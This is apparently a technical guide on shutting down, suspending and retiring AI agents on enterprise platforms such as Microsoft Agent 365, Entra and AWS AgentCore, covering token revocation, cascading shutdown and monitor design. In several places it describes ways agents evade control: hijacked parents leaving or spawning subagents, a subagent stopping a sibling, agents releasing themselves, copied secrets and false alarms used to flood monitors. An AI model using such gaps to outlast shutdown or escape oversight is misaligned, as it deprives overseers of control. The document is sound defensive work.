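Microsoft's quarantine usefully limited discovery, but it did not take away an agent's access. When Microsoft (2025) announced Agent 365, it presented quarantine as a way to stop users from discovering unsanctioned agents. Entra's registry had a ready-made Quarantined collection, a group of agents with shared discovery rules. Microsoft describes the reverse effect there, saying that agents in the collection could not discover other users or agents. It explains that collections governed which agents could find one another, while Entra's groups governed who could sign in and reach data. A quarantined purchasing agent could therefore have kept its login and its right to place orders.

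The page for managing collections disappeared along with Entra's registry page in May 2026. The actions Microsoft now lists for Agent 365 include blocking an agent, deleting it and giving it a new owner, but none is called quarantine. Blocking is the nearest equivalent. It prevents anyone in the organisation from using the agent, but where it applies depends on where a developer built the agent. It applies across Microsoft's office products for agents from Copilot Studio or Agent Builder, but only in Copilot Chat for agents from Foundry or SharePoint. Blocking a Foundry agent that pays suppliers from a queue of invoices might therefore cut off its chat users without stopping the payments.

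In AWS's registry, deprecation also affects only discovery. Agents log in with accounts that belong to AgentCore, a separate service, so changing a registry record doesn't affect those accounts.

A company can write its own program to disable an agent's account and stop its process when the agent's record is deprecated. AWS now sends an event when a record becomes deprecated, as well as when one is submitted, and the company can use the deprecation event to start that program. A company that wrote its event rules for the preview has to update them, because the event source has a new name that the old rules won't match.

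Changes to a registry can also stop agents that nobody meant to remove. When Microsoft retired Entra's registry pages, it told customers that their agents would work as before. Microsoft's *Agent Registry API transition to Agent 365* later warned that agents registered only through the old API would "stop functioning" unless someone registered them again before 15 June 2026. This may refer only to functions that use the registry, since an agent's identity is separate from it, but a company that depended on such an agent would have been unwise to assume so.

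### Refusing new tokens

An organization can disable an agent identity or a blueprint in Entra. To stop all agents at once, Microsoft suggests using Conditional Access, the part of Entra that decides when to issue a token. A complete halt requires three policies. One blocks tokens for agent identities, and another blocks them for the user accounts that some agents have. The third stops people from signing in to agents, which also stops agents from acting on those people's behalf. The policies also apply to new agents, but they don't prevent anyone from creating them.

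Microsoft advises administrators to run these policies in report-only mode first, to see what they would block. This makes sense for a planned pause, but during an incident it would leave the agents running, so it is better to test the policies in advance.

These controls don't cover some agents. Earlier versions of Copilot Studio and Foundry gave agents ordinary service principals, so policies for agent identities don't apply to those agents. Microsoft warns that blocking agent identities may lead teams to build new agents on ordinary program accounts, which are harder to recognise as agents.

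Disabling one identity is also not enough if someone has stolen the secret it uses to log in. That secret belongs to the blueprint, so a thief could still log in as other agents made from the purchasing agent's blueprint. The administrator has to either replace the secret or disable the whole blueprint, but disabling the blueprint stops those other agents too.

An agent that already has a token doesn't need to log in again until the token expires. Insinuator's *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID* (2026) explains that Entra's access tokens are self-contained. A service checks a token's signature and contents without contacting Entra, so it can keep accepting the token after an administrator disables the account. One Internet-Draft proposed a list of revoked tokens that services could check regularly, but it expired without becoming a standard.

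### Revoking tokens already issued

Microsoft uses continuous access evaluation, in which Entra notifies the receiving service of important changes to an account. Microsoft's *Continuous access evaluation for workload identities* lists three events that lead to revocation for a program's account: an administrator disables it, an administrator deletes it, or Entra rates it as high risk.

The coverage includes only requests to Microsoft Graph, the programming interface for mail, files and directory data in Microsoft 365, and only from programs whose developers have opted in. It excludes managed identities, which are accounts whose credentials are managed by Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft lists service principals for a company's own applications as supported but does not mention agent identities. These may qualify because they are built on service principals, but a company should test this before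 relying on it. Even in the best case, disabling the purchasing agent could cut off access to its mailbox within minutes but leave its token for the ordering system, which is outside Graph, valid.

An administrator who suspects a program can also trigger revocation of its access tokens by marking its account as compromised. *Revoking Access Tokens for Risky Service Principals* (Office 365 for IT Pros, 2026) recommends also using a Conditional Access policy to block risky accounts. Without such a policy, revocation only forces a new login, and a hijacked agent that can still log in will soon get another token.

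### A timeline with two tokens

Suppose tokens last 60 minutes. The purchasing agent gets one at 12:00 and creates a subagent, which gets its own at 12:05. An administrator disables the purchasing agent at 12:10. If an agent can't renew its token and nobody revokes it, the remaining exposure is:

```
exposure  =  time of issue + lifetime − time of disabling

parent:    12:00 + 60 min − 12:10  =  50 min
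subagent:  12:05 + 60 min − 12:10  =  55 min
```

The subagent's figure holds only if the subagent can't renew its token. If it has its own identity, disabling the parent doesn't affect it, and it can get a new token at 13:05 and every hour after that. A cascading shutdown prevents this by disabling every descendant at the same time as the parent.

Revocation isn't instant either. It usually takes minutes, and about 15 minutes at worst, according to Graslie's *Where Continuous Access Evaluation Stops Being Continuous*. The table uses the worst case and assumes that every service supports revocation.

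| Controls | Parent's access ends | Subagent's access ends | Longest exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 13:00 | When someone disables it | No limit |
| Revocation only | By 12:25 | When someone disables it | No limit |
| Cascade only | 13:00 | 13:05 | 55 minutes |
| Both | By 12:25 | By 12:25 | 15 minutes |

The cascade matters more than revocation here because it puts a limit on the exposure. But if the subagent uses its parent's identity, disabling that identity stops both from renewing their tokens, so the last token expires at 13:05 even without a cascade.

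These figures slightly understate how long an agent could keep its access. Office 365 for IT Pros gives the usual token lifetime as 60 or 90 minutes, and with 90-minute tokens the cascade alone would leave an agent with 85 minutes of access. An agent that renewed its token just before 12:10 would keep its access for the token's full lifetime.

Whether 55 minutes is long depends on how fast the agent can do harm. The purchasing agent could place its four unapproved orders in the first minute, before its access is revoked, and then only the daily limit would contain the loss. An agent that copies a database at 10 gigabytes an hour would take about 9 gigabytes in 55 minutes and 2.5 gigabytes in 15 minutes.

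A company can also issue tokens that expire sooner. With five-minute tokens and a cascade, every agent covered by a quarantine loses its access within five minutes, even if the services don't support revocation. But a thousand busy agents would need 12,000 tokens an hour instead of 1,000, and an identity service outage longer than five minutes would stop them all.

### Orphaned instances

The subagent's process may still be running after every token has expired. Intune's block on OpenClaw is the closest Microsoft comes to halting such a process.

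Reid and colleagues trace orphaned instances to gaps in how a company manages agents' identities and life cycles, and they propose three controls. The first is recursive shutdown, in which an agent that is shutting down signals its subagents to do the same. The second is a time limit that stops each agent automatically, even if nobody knows it exists. With a 30-minute limit, a subagent that started at 12:05 would stop at 12:35. The third is a set of platform-wide limits on the number of subagents, their requests and their use of resources, which reduce what orphans can do before their time runs out.

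Recursive shutdown can fail if it relies on the parent agent to send the signal. A parent that has crashed can't send it, and a hijacked parent might deliberately leave its subagents running. The platform should therefore keep its own record of which agent created which and stop the subagents itself. It should also enforce time limits, since a hijacked subagent can't be relied on to end its own process.

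In L3M, the harness stops agents. Eisenach and colleagues explain that retiring an agent removes its working directory and deletes its grants, so nothing can run as that agent again. L3M also retires the agent's descendants, deepest first. A background program retires agents whose lifetime is over. Agents can retire others only within their own scope, so a subagent should not be able to retire its parent or a monitor elsewhere in the tree.

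If a platform retires the deepest agents first, an interrupted cascade leaves no subagent without a parent. But the parent keeps running until the end, and a hijacked parent might create new subagents while the cascade is removing the old ones. A platform that uses this order should start refusing the whole family's requests for new agents before the cascade begins.

### When a cascade stops needed work

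A subagent may have become useful to agents unrelated to its creator. Suppose the purchasing agent created a currency converter that the payroll agent now uses every night. If a cascade removes the converter along with its creator, payroll fails, and the people who run payroll may never have heard of the purchasing agent. Microsoft similarly warns that when administrators disable agent identities, features may fail quietly and users may complain to the helpdesk.

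Stopping an agent halfway through an action is also dangerous. L3M records each action before it starts, so if a process dies, its successor can recover the conversation. Eisenach and colleagues point out that performing an action and recording its result are still separate steps. If a cascade kills a buying agent after it sends a $5,000 order but before it records the supplier's reply, nobody can tell from the log whether the order went through. A replacement agent might send it again. The supplier can avoid filling the order twice by rejecting a second order with the same reference number.

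The reason for removal should determine how abrupt it is. When a project ends, an administrator can first move any useful subagent to a new parent, with a new grant from someone entitled to issue it. The platform can then let the remaining subagents finish what they have started but refuse them new work. If an attacker may control the family of agents, the company should stop all of them at once and have a person check any unfinished orders. Stopping agents is also easier to reverse than retiring them, which in L3M deletes their grants.

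### Who may suspend an agent, and who may release it

Letting agents suspend one another would make suspension fast, but it would also let a hijacked purchasing agent suspend the agent that checks its orders. When Cai and colleagues tested OpenClaw, a subagent stopped a sibling in much this way.

Letting only people suspend agents avoids this but takes time. The person who notices the problem may also lack permission to act on it. According to Microsoft, the AI Reader role lets someone see every agent in Agent 365, but changing an agent's identity requires the Agent ID Administrator role. Suppose a monitor detected the purchasing agent misbehaving at 12:02 and the administrator needed eight minutes to read the alert and respond. The purchasing agent created its subagent in that time. An automatic suspension at 12:02 could have prevented this if the enrolment service checked whether the parent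 was still in good standing.

A reasonable compromise is to let automated monitors suspend agents but allow only a person to release them. Wrongly releasing an agent could let an attacker back in, which is worse than the delay from wrongly suspending one. The monitor's account should have no other powers, and the agents it watches should have no control over it. Where the rule for suspension is simple enough, ordinary software makes a better monitor than a language model, because a suspected agent can't steer it with text.

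Many directories treat suspension and release as two values of one setting, so an account that can suspend an agent can also release it. If the monitor should only be able to suspend agents, the company needs a small service between the monitor and the directory that accepts requests to suspend and refuses requests to release.

It is unclear how much of this Agent 365 can do. Microsoft says in its overview of agent management that rules can automatically block risky agents. But the settings page lists only the installation and reassignment rules already described, and Microsoft describes an administrator reviewing the affected agents before a rule runs. A company should confirm that a rule blocks a test agent before relying on automatic blocking. Entra's revocation of tokens for high-risk accounts is closer to automatic suspension, though its coverage is narrow.

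#### Suspension as a weapon

Automatic suspension gives attackers a new way to cause trouble, because they can stop an agent just by making it look hijacked. A supplier could send a suspicious-looking quotation to all forty of a company's purchasing agents, and the monitor might suspend every one. If a person needs 20 minutes to check each agent, checking all forty takes more than 13 hours, and most of the company's orders wait in the meantime.

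Suspensions made by mistake also add to the queue. If a monitor wrongly suspends 1% of 1,000 agents each day, someone spends over three hours a day releasing those ten agents, and may soon start releasing them without checking them.

A limit on automatic suspensions, such as five an hour, would prevent a mass shutdown. But an attacker could use up the limit by getting five harmless agents suspended, and then hijack a sixth. After reaching the limit, the monitor could remove only the most dangerous permission from each further agent it would have suspended, so that a purchasing agent could still collect quotations but not place orders.

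Reid and colleagues suggest similar partial measures for human reviewers, who should be able to pause one workflow, revoke access to a tool, undo actions that have not yet taken effect, or switch to manual operation. An attacker who triggers a false alarm gains less if the agent loses one tool than if it is stopped entirely.

### Retiring an agent for good

Before retiring an agent, a company should find out which systems it can use, which secrets it can read, what it owns and who depends on it. This is much easier while the agent's records still exist.

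To remove an agent's grants, the company has to look beyond the agent's own account. The agent's name may appear on a supplier's list of approved buyers or in the rules of a database that has its own logins. The agent may also have read secrets that weren't issued in its name, such as the password to a supplier's ordering site. Eisenach and colleagues note that an agent that can read a key can copy it into a file it is allowed to publish, and L3M can't retrieve the copy afterwards. The company therefore has to replace every secret the agent could read.

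The next step is to settle who owns the retiring agent, because files, scheduled jobs and other agents may depend on it or on its owner. When an administrator assigns a new owner in Agent 365, that person can edit and delete the agent and gets the files the previous owner uploaded, while the previous owner loses all access. Microsoft supports this for shared agents only if they were made in Agent Builder or Copilot Studio. The new owner should agree to the transfer first, for the same reasons that an owner should agree when an agent enrols.

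Deleting an Agent Builder agent in Agent 365 is irreversible and also deletes its files, which can destroy evidence. Entra gives administrators 30 days to restore what they delete. If an administrator restores a blueprint's principal (its account in the company's directory) before the background cleanup has run, the agent identities under it are unaffected. After the cleanup, Microsoft says, the administrator has to restore each identity individually, which could mean 250 separate restorations. It is safer to disable a blueprint, wait to see what breaks, and delete it later.

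Entra's audit log records each identity that the cleanup removes, but it lists a background task as the actor instead of the administrator who deleted the blueprint, perhaps days earlier. The company should therefore keep its own record of who ordered the retirement and why.

L3M keeps a retired agent's log and work, and its ledger records the agent's parent and the grants it received. These records help investigators, but they may also contain the planted instruction that hijacked the agent. L3M lets someone start a new agent from any point in another agent's log, and the new agent inherits the conversation up to that point. If that point comes after the hijack, the new agent inherits the planted instruction too.

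#### Names and SCIM

A company should never give a retired agent's name to a new one. The new agent would inherit the old one's history and perhaps its access, because any approval list or filter that still contains the name would apply to it. An auditor could also mistake one agent's actions for the other's. Permanent identifiers solve most of this problem where systems use them, but people often write rules using readable names instead.

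AWS's uniqueness rule for internal names might not stop a new record from reusing an old name. If records have version numbers, only the combination of name and version has to be unique, so the new record would just need a different version. Deprecating a record instead of deleting it at least keeps the old entry visible to curators who check.

SCIM, the standard for creating and removing accounts across systems, could help with accounts outside the company's directory. A directory can use it to send a supplier's marketplace a notice that an account is no longer active or a request to delete it. SCIM also requires each record to have a permanent identifier that the system may never reassign, which fits the rule on names. Its core standard covers people and groups, and proposals at the Internet Engineering Task Force would add a record type for agents.

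That would make removal more consistent, but only at the level of accounts. A marketplace that marks the purchasing agent inactive may still accept tokens it issued to that agent earlier, and it can't stop a process on someone else's machine. SCIM also records whether an agent is active as a yes-or-no value, so a program that may set it to "inactive" can usually set it back. The rule that only people release agents therefore needs a separate check.

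### Tests of removal

The delays above come mostly from vendors' documentation and commentary on it, which describe how long removal should take. A company can measure its own delays with a harmless test agent that has a subagent, a sub-subagent and a scheduled job, each with its own token. It disables the test agent at a known time, and a script then checks every ten seconds whether each agent still appears in search, can get a new token, can use its old token and is still running. The company should record when each check last succeeded for each service, because access to a mailbox may end sooner than access to the ordering system.

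The longest delay matters more than the average, since an attacker will use whichever route stays open. The test should also cover several kinds of failure:

- the parent crashes instead of shutting down properly;
- the subagent loses its network connection before the shutdown and regains it afterwards;
- the parent keeps requesting new subagents while the cascade runs;
- the suspended agent tries to release itself, or asks another agent to do it.

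Reid and colleagues recommend a broader version of this, in which testers deliberately make subagents unavailable, delay their replies or corrupt their results, and then measure whether the whole system contains the fault or amplifies it. For removal, testers would also count the legitimate jobs that fail and the orders that are lost or duplicated, because a cascade that stops every agent in ten seconds is less useful if it also stops payroll.

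The company can test its staff by putting a few suspended test agents with clear signs of a hijack into the release queue. It should compare how many they release on quiet days with how many they release after a burst of false alarms. If they release many more after the burst, an attacker could get a hijacked agent released by triggering false alarms first.
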